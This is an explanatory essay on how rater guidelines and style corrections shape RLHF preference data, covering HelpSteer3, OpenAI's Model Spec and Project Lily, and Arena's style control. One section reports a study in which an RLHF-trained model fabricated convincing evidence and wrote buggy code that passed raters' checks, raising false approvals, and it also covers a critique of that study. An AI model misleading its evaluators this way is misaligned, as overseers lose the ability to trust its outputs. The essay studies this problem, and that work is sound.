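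Both answers do what the prompt asks, so they tie on instruction following, the first criterion in HelpSteer2-Preference. Only Response 1 is correct, so it wins on the second criterion, correctness, and the tidy layout doesn't affect the rating. The guidelines call for "much better" when only one answer is correct, so the rater records −3.

InstructGPT's evaluation instructions also favour Response 1. Response 2 may be much more helpful in other respects, but the gap in truthfulness is more than slight, so the exception doesn't apply. Under the order of criteria used for training, the outcome would depend on how the labeler understood helpfulness. A labeler who thinks about someone following the steps would reject Response 2, while one who thinks about how much each answer covers could choose it.

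HelpSteer3 gives the same result as HelpSteer2-Preference if the rater scores overall helpfulness with the error in mind. On its scale of 1 to 5, a rater might give Response 1 a 5 and Response 2 a 2. The guidelines link the strength of the preference to the gap between these scores:

- a gap of 0 to 1 means "slightly better"
- a gap of 1 to 2 means "better"
- a gap of 2 or more means "much better"

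The gap here is 3, so the verdict is again −3.

Now suppose another rater spots the wrong terminal but likes everything else in Response 2. This rater gives it a 4, "mostly helpful", and also gives Response 1 a 4 because it explains so little. The guidelines allow only "slightly better" when the scores are equal, but they also call for "much better" when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. The rater is supposed to keep the scores and the ranking consistent, so they have to change one or the other. The choice affects training because NVIDIA gives strong preferences more weight than slight ones.

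Putting correctness first gives priority only to errors that the rater finds. A rater who misses the error will probably choose Response 2 under either set of guidelines. Under HelpSteer2-Preference, the two answers then seem to tie on instruction following and correctness, so the rater decides on formatting, where Response 2 is better. Under HelpSteer3, Response 2 gets the higher helpfulness score from the start.

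NVIDIA's filter for widely split verdicts catches some of these cases. If two of three raters recorded −3 and the third recorded 1, it would discard the pair. That keeps a mixed verdict out of the data, but it also loses a pair in which accuracy and presentation favored different answers. With five raters, three verdicts of −3 would be kept, and the pair would enter the data with the correct preference. If three of the five missed the error and recorded 1, the pair would enter with the wrong preference.

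### Why overall helpfulness comes first

HelpSteer3 defines overall helpfulness as a rating that takes in all the other scores, along with "any other relevant quality consideration not captured yet". Raters base the ranking and its strength mainly on this rating, so the top criterion already includes correctness, clarity and length, weighted however the rater chooses. Raters give a 5, the highest score, only to an answer that carries out the request accurately and without unnecessary information, so an error they notice should rule out a 5. The lower scores are defined by how far the answer meets the user's needs, and the instructions set no maximum score for an answer with a major mistake.

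One argument for this arrangement is that a strict order can produce absurd verdicts, such as the win for the fictitious inventions, and no list anticipates everything that makes an answer useful. The arrangement also matches what raters were already doing. In HelpSteer2-Preference, where overall helpfulness was not in the order, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the gap in two answers' helpfulness scores and the strength of the preference between them. The same people scored and compared the answers, so the two measures were bound to be closely related.

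But if raters were already ranking by overall impression, making it the top criterion does little to correct their rankings. A rater who prefers longer answers can give the longer one an extra helpfulness point without breaking any rule. Capping the score, for example at 2 for an answer with an error that defeats the user's purpose, would leave less room for this.

### Public behaviour documents as rater instructions

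The documents that developers publish on how their models should behave could also serve as guidelines for raters. OpenAI (2024) said it intended researchers and data labelers to use its Model Spec, first released as a draft dated 8 May 2024, as guidelines when creating data for RLHF. The company had not yet used the Spec in that form, although parts of it came from documentation already used for RLHF. OpenAI was also working on techniques to let models learn from the Spec directly.

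In the corresponding passage of a later version, OpenAI writes that it is training its models to align with the Spec's principles, which shifts the emphasis from the people who create the data to the models themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a way to make intended behaviour explicit outside the training process too, in a form that users, policymakers and the public can read. Raters may still work from it, but OpenAI notes that the public version may leave out some details, so the published text is an uncertain guide to what they see.

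OpenAI released the version of the Model Spec that followed the first draft into the public domain (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*), so other developers and vendors are free to adapt it. A developer that gave it to raters would still need to add an order of criteria, because this version handles conflicts mainly through a chain of command, which ranks whose instructions the model should follow. In the jump-start example, both answers respond to the same request from the same user, so the chain of command can't determine which should rank higher. The default behaviours in the 2024 launch post include expressing uncertainty and being "thorough but efficient", and a rater choosing between a thorough answer and an efficient one would need to know which quality comes first.

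## Rules on length and formatting

Even when instructions rank correctness above length and layout, raters still need to know which extra text counts as padding and how much credit a neat layout can earn. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 guidelines cover both. Their rules on length fit well with putting correctness first, but one of their rules on formatting does not.

### Length in HelpSteer3

Raters score every answer for verbosity, from 1 for the most succinct to 5 for the most wordy or detailed. They judge length against what the prompt called for, so two answers with the same number of words can get different scores. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while "yes" with a restatement of the question and a reason is verbose. The score doesn't measure quality, so a very long answer gets a 5 whether the extra text is repetition or "rich and insightful detail".

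Wang and colleagues instruct raters that the length score should usually have no direct effect on the ranking, because good answers can be short or long. Under other criteria, raters penalise answers that are too long or too short, and they use length itself only to break ties.

| Rule | Effect on a padded answer | Effect on a long, useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity usually doesn't affect the ranking | Its length alone costs it nothing | Its length alone costs it nothing |
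| Irrelevant or repeated text lowers the clarity score | It drops to 4 for a little of this, 3 for a lot, and 2 if most of the text is irrelevant | It keeps its score, and relevant extra explanation can win it the comparison |
| Missing information lowers the correctness score | It gains nothing, because filler doesn't supply what is missing | It beats a shorter answer that leaves out something important |
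| Raters slightly prefer the shorter of two tied answers | It loses narrowly if the rater saw no harm in the padding | It loses narrowly if the rater saw no value in the extra detail |

Suppose an AI gives three correct answers to the earlier question about whether eggs take longer to boil in the mountains. The short one is the same two-sentence explanation as before. The padded one adds a compliment on the question, a paragraph on the nutritional value of eggs and a closing summary. The long, useful one adds that the boiling point falls by about 1°C for every 300 metres of altitude, so turning up the heat won't help and the eggs need more time.

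The short answer should be rated above the padded one. The nutrition paragraph lowers the padded answer's clarity score, and only an answer without unnecessary information can get a 5 for overall helpfulness. If the padded answer gets a 4 and the short one a 5, the rater may rate the short one either "slightly better" or "better", so a padded answer tends to lose by a small margin.

The long, useful answer should rank above the short one, because raters should generally prefer answers that "provide more clarity via relevant additional explanations". This rule falls under clarity, the same criterion that penalises irrelevant text, so the rating depends on what the rater finds relevant. Without clearly breaking a rule, a rater who thinks the user only wanted a yes or no could call the advice about heat unnecessary, and another who likes thorough answers could decide that the nutrition paragraph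 belongs there.

Wang and colleagues give two versions of the tie-break rule. In the order of criteria, they let raters prefer an answer for its length when two answers tie on everything ranked above length, but don't specify whether to prefer the longer or the shorter one. A rater who read only that version could break every tie in favour of the longer answer. In the instructions on how strong a preference to record, they tell raters to prefer the shorter answer by the smallest margin.

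The version that favours the shorter answer has a larger effect than its small margin suggests, because the HelpSteer3 scale has no option for a tie. Three raters who see no real difference between two answers may split −1, −1 and 1, which keeps the pair out of training. If all three follow the rule, they record the same slight preference for the shorter answer, and the pair stays in. Across thousands of near-ties, this adds a weak but consistent preference for brevity to the data, including in some cases where the longer answer contains useful detail that the raters overlooked.

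However, the rule only affects raters who consider two answers tied. Raters who are impressed by length already prefer the longer answer, so the rule doesn't change their choice.

Wang and colleagues counted keywords in raters' written reasons and found words about length or detail in 31.2 percent of them, compared with 49.4 percent for correctness and 49.5 percent for coherence. The first figure is only a rough measure of how often length came up, because it includes "comprehensive", "detailed" and "thorough", which a rater might use to say that the other answer left something out. This may be why it looks high for a quality that should rarely affect the ranking directly. Among coding prompts the share was 38.0 percent, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their instruction that raters check whether code contains enough comments. If they are right, one added instruction changed what raters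 wrote about, but coding answers are also longer than the others, which may explain some of the difference.

### Formatting in HelpSteer3

When a prompt asks for a particular format, such as a table, and the answer uses bullet points instead, HelpSteer3 raters treat this as a failure to follow instructions and lower the correctness score. Otherwise they judge layout as part of clarity, and should generally prefer an answer that is easier to read because of its "appropriate use of paragraphs, lists, tables, etc."

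The word "appropriate" is nearly the only limit NVIDIA sets on formatting. Raters can tick a box for awkward phrasing or a formatting issue, but NVIDIA doesn't explain when headings or bold type become excessive. One rater might see a formatting issue in a three-sentence answer under three headings, and another might find it readable.

NVIDIA then links formatting to the strength of the preference:

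- minor differences in clarity and formatting call for "slightly better"
- a significantly clearer or better-formatted answer calls for "better", if both answers are correct and follow the instructions
- major differences in readability and formatting call for "much better"

The rule for "better" applies only when both answers are correct, but the rule for "much better" has no such condition. Suppose one answer is correct but is an unbroken block of text, and the other is beautifully laid out but contains a major mistake. The rule on major mistakes supports −3, and the rule on formatting supports 3. Correctness ranks above clarity in the order of criteria, so the correct answer wins.

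The order of criteria doesn't determine how strong the preference should be when both answers are correct. A rater who sees a major difference in layout can record −3, the same score as in the jump-start example, where one answer's mistake about a battery terminal could damage two cars. Because NVIDIA gives stronger preferences more weight in training, the two pairs would count equally.

Another rule makes this less likely, because "much better" requires a gap of at least two points in overall helpfulness. The badly laid-out answer could therefore score no higher than 3, which Wang and colleagues define as an answer that "misses the overall goal" of the request in some way. A correct answer rarely does that just because it lacks paragraph breaks. It might if the user needs to follow twenty steps while repairing something, and a strong verdict would then be fair. A careful rater would seldom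 give the strongest verdict for layout alone, but a rater who relies on the list of strengths could do so often. NVIDIA could prevent this by adding the condition it already attaches to "better" to "much better" as well, and by letting differences in layout earn at most "better" unless they make an answer unusable.

### Project Lily's style targets

OpenAI has been giving its raters targets for style. In *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), published by 404 Media on 14 September, Cox reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. Internal documents seen by 404 Media showed contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree with users) and to stop presenting itself as human.

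According to *Inside Project Lily*, an International Business Times Australia article relaying the report, contractors summarize what the user was trying to accomplish, then critique several versions of the answer and rate them from 1 to 7. Their targets include fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and more restrained, professional language. Báo Gia Lai, a Vietnamese newspaper that also relayed the report, lists the targets as avoiding a mechanical style, unsuitable emojis and excessive flattery, and adds that contractors must point out what is and isn't appropriate in each answer.

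The two accounts of the emoji target would lead to different ratings. If contractors are steering the model towards fewer emojis, they would rate an answer with an emoji below an otherwise identical answer without one. An emoji in a birthday message wouldn't lower the rating if only unsuitable emojis count against an answer. Neither outlet quotes the wording, so it isn't clear which rule the contractors apply.

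Neither outlet describes an order of criteria or any rule on length or headings. The reports show that OpenAI asks raters to judge style, but not how much weight to give it relative to accuracy. The weight matters because emojis are even easier to spot than length, and a rater in a hurry could start choosing the plainer answer without checking its facts. Writing down the user's goal first may help, because raters can then check the extra paragraphs against it. HelpSteer3 raters have to judge relevance without that step.

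International Business Times Australia also reports a contractor's complaint that the guidelines change frequently and have at times contradicted one another. Báo Gia Lai describes the requirements as sometimes hard to reconcile. Both accounts trace back to the same person, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The problem is plausible, though, since HelpSteer3's published guidelines contain two different tie-break rules and overlap awkwardly on formatting.

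Frequent changes also make old ratings hard to use unless OpenAI records which version of the guidelines each rating followed. Mercor, which processes the contractors' payments according to International Business Times Australia, recommends this in its guide, but the reports don't mention whether OpenAI does it.

### Correcting for style afterwards

Another approach is to let people vote as they like and estimate the effect of style afterwards. Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, works this way. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. They have no criteria to follow, so the votes are descriptive in the terms of Röttger and colleagues. The site ranks the models by these votes.

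The usual ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating β and predicts the winner from the difference between the two ratings. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group then running the site introduced "style control", which adds the style of the two answers to the prediction:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and each z measures how far the answers differ in one feature: length, or the number of headings, bold passages or lists. The coefficient γ for each feature estimates how strongly voters respond to it. A computer fits the β and γ values together from all the votes. When longer answers win more often than the models' ratings would predict, the fit raises the coefficient for length and takes that advantage out of the ratings. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*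 (2024), the purpose of this adjustment is to find out what people would prefer if every model had the same style.

LMSYS measures each difference between two answers relative to their total. For length, z is (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B), rescaled to make it comparable with the other features. Before rescaling, a gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) gives a difference of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

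Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, which means that an answer one standard deviation (a typical-sized difference) longer than its rival had about 28 percent higher odds of winning. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold type were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, which correspond to 2 or 3 percent higher odds. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Some rankings changed a lot. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

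Style control has been the default view on Arena's main leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which applies the same method to its own votes. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) added the number of emojis and the emotional tone to the list of features. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently on the leaderboard for models that search the web, so in August 2025 Arena went back to the ordinary ranking there while it studied the difference.

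In May 2026 Arena used the same kind of correction for two other biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Removing these effects is easy to justify because, for example, an answer's position on the screen doesn't affect its quality. Correcting for length and layout is harder to justify because they can make an answer better.

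### Whether the correction removes bias or quality

The newest test uses votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, which also turns style control on by default. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models and controlled for more features than Arena does, including vocabulary and sentence structure. With all these features included, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11.0 percent higher odds of winning, and the same increase in length with 8.3 percent higher odds. The figure for emojis was 3.3 percent, so these voters slightly favoured something that OpenAI's contractors are reportedly working to reduce. Variety of vocabulary had a stronger association than any of these, at 16.8 percent, and neither the HelpSteer3 rules nor the reported Project Lily targets address it.

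The estimates also varied with the length of the conversation and of the answers. Bold text was associated with 15.8 percent higher odds of winning when the user voted after a single question, but only 3.1 percent after a longer conversation. Extra length was associated with 44.6 percent higher odds among shorter answers and 6.3 percent among longer ones. Because users choose whether to continue a conversation, the drop for bold text doesn't prove that reading more makes people less impressed by it. A single coefficient for each feature hides these differences, so a correction that is right on average will be wrong for many individual votes.

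The full set of controls moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the corrected order more believable, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this impression is based on what people already expect.

They therefore compared the rankings with seven independent tests of ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. If style control removed only bias, the corrected ranking should have matched those tests better, but controlling for formatting gave a slightly weaker match on all seven. For the Epoch index, the correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 with formatting controlled and 0.635 with every feature controlled. The differences between the raw and formatting-controlled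 rankings are small enough to be due to chance. Only 38 models had an Epoch score, and the two that moved furthest on the live leaderboard were not among them. Tests of ability also don't measure whether an answer is easy to read, so they can't show whether good formatting deserves credit.

Zilinskas and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. Formatting may sway voters regardless of content, so that the correction removes a bias, or better models may also organise their answers better, so that it removes credit for real quality. Models that used more bold text, lists and headings tended to have higher ratings, which fits both explanations. LMSYS raised the same problem in 2024, with the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Only an experiment that varies presentation while keeping the content fixed could tell these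 explanations apart.

Lambert argues in *Beyond “Just Style”* that style is part of the product because it is intertwined with the information itself, and that a model that is more enjoyable to use delivers real value. He attributes the high position of Meta's Llama 3 on Arena to answers that were more fun, succinct and clever than those of its rivals. He also writes that average users often like longer and more complete answers. But he notes that some models trained for chattiness have done worse at mathematics or coding, and that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. A user's preference is therefore a weak reason to reward an answer that only feels thorough.

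### Choosing between rules and corrections

Written rules work on individual pairs. A HelpSteer3 rater can penalise 300 words of filler and reward 300 words of useful advice, whereas style control adjusts both equally because it measures only their length. Written rules have a large advantage for a developer that trains on preference pairs, since style control corrects the ratings of whole models and leaves each vote unchanged. Developers can make a similar correction in a reward model by including a separate term for style during training and dropping it afterwards, but it would still treat filler and useful advice of the same length alike.

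The rules work only if raters notice padding and apply the rules consistently, and experiments by Hosking and colleagues suggest that raters miss much of the repetition in confident or technical answers. Rules also make the ratings reflect the developer's taste. If OpenAI later decides that its rules discouraged emojis too much, it can't recover the ratings its contractors would have given under looser ones. Style control keeps the original votes, so Arena can change or drop the correction at any time and show rankings with and without it. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that sites publish the two side by side. A developer could get some of the same flexibility by having raters score style separately from accuracy, as HelpSteer3 does with verbosity, and deciding later how much each score should count.

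## Rules on confidence and the checking of facts

A rule about confidence is harder to write than one about length, because a confident tone is a fault only when the answer is wrong or the facts are in doubt. Raters can apply "give no credit for padding" to almost any pair of answers, but they can apply "penalise unfounded certainty" only once they have found the error. In experiments by Hosking and colleagues, raters missed most of the factual errors in authoritative answers, so they could rarely have applied such a rule.

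Simpler rules on tone also cause problems. If the guidelines reward hedging, an answer that adds doubt to a plain fact beats one that states it directly, while penalising hedging lets a bluff beat an honest "I'm not sure". Developers want an answer's certainty to match its chance of being right, which researchers call calibration, but a rater can't judge this from a single pair of answers. If a model uses "probably" in ten answers and seven are right, the word is well chosen, but a rater who sees one of the three wrong answers sees only a hedged mistake.

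### Uncertain questions in HelpSteer3

In NVIDIA's guidelines, Wang and colleagues focus more on problems with the question than on the tone of the answer. When a question has a false premise, is ambiguous or has no definite answer, they tell raters that the response that "addresses such mistake or uncertainty should generally be preferred". They place this rule under correctness and completeness, so it outranks clarity and layout.

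A user might ask why Einstein failed mathematics at school, although he didn't. One answer describes his struggles in three lively paragraphs, and the other explains in two sentences that the story is a myth. The rule favours the short answer. It also favours giving a range for the population of ancient Rome over a single exact figure, because historians' estimates differ widely.

The rule still depends on what the rater knows. A rater who believes the Einstein story may prefer the three-paragraph answer. But the two answers contradict each other, which gives an attentive rater a reason to look the story up. If both answers repeat the myth, nothing in them prompts the rater to check it.

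Raters can also tick a box when an answer should have addressed a false premise, mistake or ambiguity. Wang and colleagues limit the box to cases where the omission makes the answer confusing or misleading. It doesn't apply when the answer follows a natural reading of the prompt. For example, someone who asks how far away the Moon is wants the distance from Earth, so the box doesn't apply to an answer that gives only that distance.

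These rules cover questions that are uncertain in themselves, but not questions with a definite answer that the model isn't sure of. The table applies the guidelines to four possible answers to "How high is Kilimanjaro?" (the correct answer is 5,895 metres).

| Answer | Treatment under HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|
| "5,895 metres." | Correct |
| "I think it's 5,895 metres, but I'm not certain." | Correct, but loses a tie with the plain answer because it is longer |
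| "5,100 metres." | Incorrect |
| "I think it's 5,100 metres, but please check." | Incorrect, with no stated credit for the warning |

The tie-break rule that favours shorter answers works against hedges, because a hedge adds words. That is reasonable when the plain answer is right. When both answers are wrong, the order proposed in *One Bias After Another* would rank the hedged one higher. A HelpSteer3 rater could do the same by arguing that the plain answer is more misleading, but under the guidelines raters should choose "neither response is valid" when neither answer is correct. NVIDIA removes any pair for which even one rater chose that option, so the data will contain few pairs in which a hedged wrong answer is preferred to a confident wrong one.

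### Refusals that appeal to uncertainty

Rewarding answers that admit doubt could also reward answers that avoid every risk by declining to help. HelpSteer3 has a box for an "unwarranted refusal" under correctness, and an answer that doesn't attempt the task "for no good reason" gets the lowest correctness score.

The guidelines are most specific about outdated knowledge. Raters judge answers against what was known at the end of July 2024, the month Spain won its fourth European Championship. If the question is how many times Spain has won, the answer "three times" loses correctness points. The answer "three times as of July 2021" does not, although the rater still ticks a box marking it as outdated. An answer may also decline to name the 2024 winner without penalty if it correctly explains that its knowledge ends before the tournament.

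In both examples, the user learns from the hedge what the limit is and when it began, and so knows what to look up. A vague reminder that information may have changed would be less useful, but Wang and colleagues don't explain how to treat one.

The instructions also don't define an unwarranted refusal. Suppose a user asks who was mayor of a small town in 1974, and the model replies that it doesn't know. A rater who finds the name in ten seconds may call the refusal unwarranted, although the model had no search engine. An honest refusal could then lose to a made-up name if the rater doesn't check that name too. Under the definition of a perfectly helpful answer, an answer that can't meet a request can still earn top marks by giving "useful context and rationale", but this applies to impossible requests, and it is possible to name a mayor.

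### Permission to search

Wang and colleagues encourage HelpSteer3 raters to check facts with a public search engine, using sources that aren't behind a paywall. Their earlier rule for HelpSteer2-Preference was stricter and required raters to search when unsure.

Even the stronger rule may fail when an answer sounds confident, because raters are then less likely to feel unsure. A trigger that raters can observe would work better. For example, the guidelines could require a search whenever two answers disagree on a fact that matters to the user. Raters could apply that rule without first doubting either answer, although it wouldn't catch an error that both answers share.

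The guidelines also tell raters not to include the links they used in their written reasons. This keeps the reasons uniform, but a reviewer who reads "Response 1 gives the wrong date" can't tell whether the rater looked up the date. A separate field for the source would solve this without changing the reasons.

Raters may not use AI tools such as ChatGPT, and both data vendors took measures to prevent it. The likely motive is a problem Wang and colleagues describe in datasets where GPT-4 replaced human raters. Their quality can't exceed GPT-4's accuracy as a judge, and GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. Raters who pasted pairs into a chatbot would introduce the same faults into data that NVIDIA had paid people to produce. Search engines make the ban harder to follow, because many now show an AI-written summary above the links. The guidelines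 prohibit copying AI-generated text but don't mention reading such a summary.

### Raters asked only about correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had raters judge answers only on correctness. The answers came from a model before and after RLHF, and the raters did not know which version had written them. The experiment covered two tasks, with 250 questions each.

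In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 native English speakers hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

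In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write their own tests and run the code.

Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

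The table shows two measures, in percent. The error rate is the share of all judgments that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct, counted only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
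| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Training made the model's answers barely more accurate, but raters approved them 6.0 to 14.3 points more often. Raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's answers. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setup, between 71 and 90 percent of raters made more errors after the model was trained.

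When Wen and colleagues examined the answers, they found that both versions of the reading model invented evidence. The untrained version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained version invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently. In programming, the untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while some of the trained model's faulty programs passed every test the rater wrote. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, so raters depended more on their tests.

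The error rates from before training matter as much to guideline writers as the increase. Even then, raters who had the passage and a bonus for being right misjudged more than 40 percent of the reading answers, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read. Raters had three minutes, so they could only look for the relevant part or trust the argument. This was a hard test, because the model had already learned to argue for its choice before this training, and everyday chatbot answers may be easier to check.

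### The dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of its result. They presented their critique at ICLR, the machine learning conference that had published the original paper.

Their main objection is to the reading task, in which the model received only about the first tenth of a typical passage during training. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, judged that more than 86 percent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage. Under these conditions, the model can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

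Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to more than 70 percent, and rewards no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but rewards still didn't rise while accuracy fell. The original effect therefore seems to depend on more than the missing text, but they did not isolate what else caused it.

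Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They added that common training software often shortens texts, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper didn't mention these choices.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes answers this much more misleading. It has less bearing on the findings about the raters, who had the full passage in the reading task and whose error rates before RLHF don't depend on how the reward worked. Chandna and colleagues retrained the model in only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human part of the study. They found smaller problems in the programming task, where the software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat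 surprised if those problems explained most of the programming result.

### Raters outside their field

Some raters can't check an answer no matter how much time they have. HelpSteer3 deals with this partly through recruitment. Raters of science and mathematics prompts needed a degree in a relevant subject, and raters of coding prompts needed experience as software engineers. Raters in the general group had to skip any task if the prompt required more than trivial code or either answer contained it. There was no such rule for other subjects, so they had to rate answers to difficult history questions.

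Google did the opposite with the contractors who rate its Gemini models. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on internal guidance for raters at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" were to skip the task under the earlier guidelines. The new ones read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

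One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass the task to "someone better". Google told Engadget that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

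This defence works if Google keeps the ratings of each part separate and reads the notes. If a rater who can't follow a proof gives it one overall score, that score will reflect what the rater could judge, such as layout, tone and length. Ranking correctness first doesn't help here, just as it doesn't help when a rater overlooks an error. Even if the ratings aren't used in training, they could lead a developer to mistake a model that presents its answers well for an accurate one.

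The old rule also had drawbacks. Raters who can skip freely can avoid difficult prompts, and a prompt that everyone skips produces no data. Sending skipped tasks to specialists, as the contractor assumed Google was doing, would solve both problems but cost more. Engadget didn't report whether Google considered it.

### Help from another model

Developers have also tried giving raters an AI assistant to find errors. An early example is OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases where the code contained a naturally occurring error. The critic models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

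The critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to mark down correct code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. McAleese and colleagues therefore found human raters useful, mostly for rejecting false alarms. The 63 percent figure measures human preference, so it is weaker evidence than the count of bugs.

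More recent studies looked at what raters do when the assistant is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged whether claims were factually correct, with help from a fact-checking assistant that could present its work in several ways. The comparison covered only examples on which the model's confidence was 0.62 or below. On examples the assistant had judged correctly, raters who saw only its evidence and search results were 79.3 percent accurate, compared with 71.3 percent for raters without the evidence. On examples the assistant had misjudged, accuracy was 64.0 percent with the evidence and 61.5 percent without, a difference small enough to be chance.

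No other form of help did both. The forms that helped most when the assistant was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. One possible reason is that the assistant can draw a wrong conclusion from sound evidence, while a rater who sees only the evidence can still reach the right one.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern when people saw the model's suggested answers. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain of 5.3 points wasn't statistically significant. People adopted 77 percent of the correct suggestions and 61 percent of the incorrect ones, so they were only slightly more likely to trust the model when it was right.

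Relying on the assistant reduced these people's accuracy less than one might expect from the 61 percent figure. Those who adopted an incorrect suggestion were right 22.0 percent of the time, and those who rejected it were right 28.9 percent of the time. The method is called "Top-2" assistance, so participants probably saw two candidate answers, which would explain how someone could follow a wrong suggestion and still be right. The questions were hard for people with or without help. For a developer, the larger problem is that raters repeat the model's verdicts on the questions where an independent opinion is most valuable.

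People did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Reviewers in that study checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Those with an AI assistant generally did better than either reviewers or the assistant alone. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and its correct advice helped more than its wrong advice hurt. They answered a separate question for each requirement, which may have made the mistakes easier to spot. A rater comparing two chatbot answers has to work out which claims need checking before an assistant's advice is much use.

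These results suggest a narrower ban than HelpSteer3's. A developer could still prohibit raters from asking a chatbot which answer is better, but give them a tool that lists the claims in each answer next to passages from sources. None of these studies tested such a tool on preference pairs, and raters could take another shortcut by favouring the answer with more sources.

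## Separate scores, training and checks on raters

Raters read the guidelines at the start of a project and then judge hundreds of pairs, so they easily forget a rule or stop applying it. To rely less on memory, developers and vendors also ask for a separate score for each quality, give entry tests, include hidden tasks with known answers, assign several raters to each pair and limit how fast raters work. These measures catch careless raters fairly well, but they do less to counter a preference for long or confident answers, because careful raters often share it.

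### Separate scores

For NVIDIA's original HelpSteer dataset, raters gave each answer its five scores and recorded nothing else. HelpSteer3 raters do much more. For each answer, Wang and colleagues ask them to:

- give five scores from 1 to 5
- tick any of 12 boxes that apply, five about correctness (such as "Key information is missing") and seven about coherence (such as "Contains repetitions")
- explain the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, without mentioning the other answer

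Raters then record a preference and a short reason for it. Each pair requires ten scores, 24 boxes and 110 to 550 words of writing.

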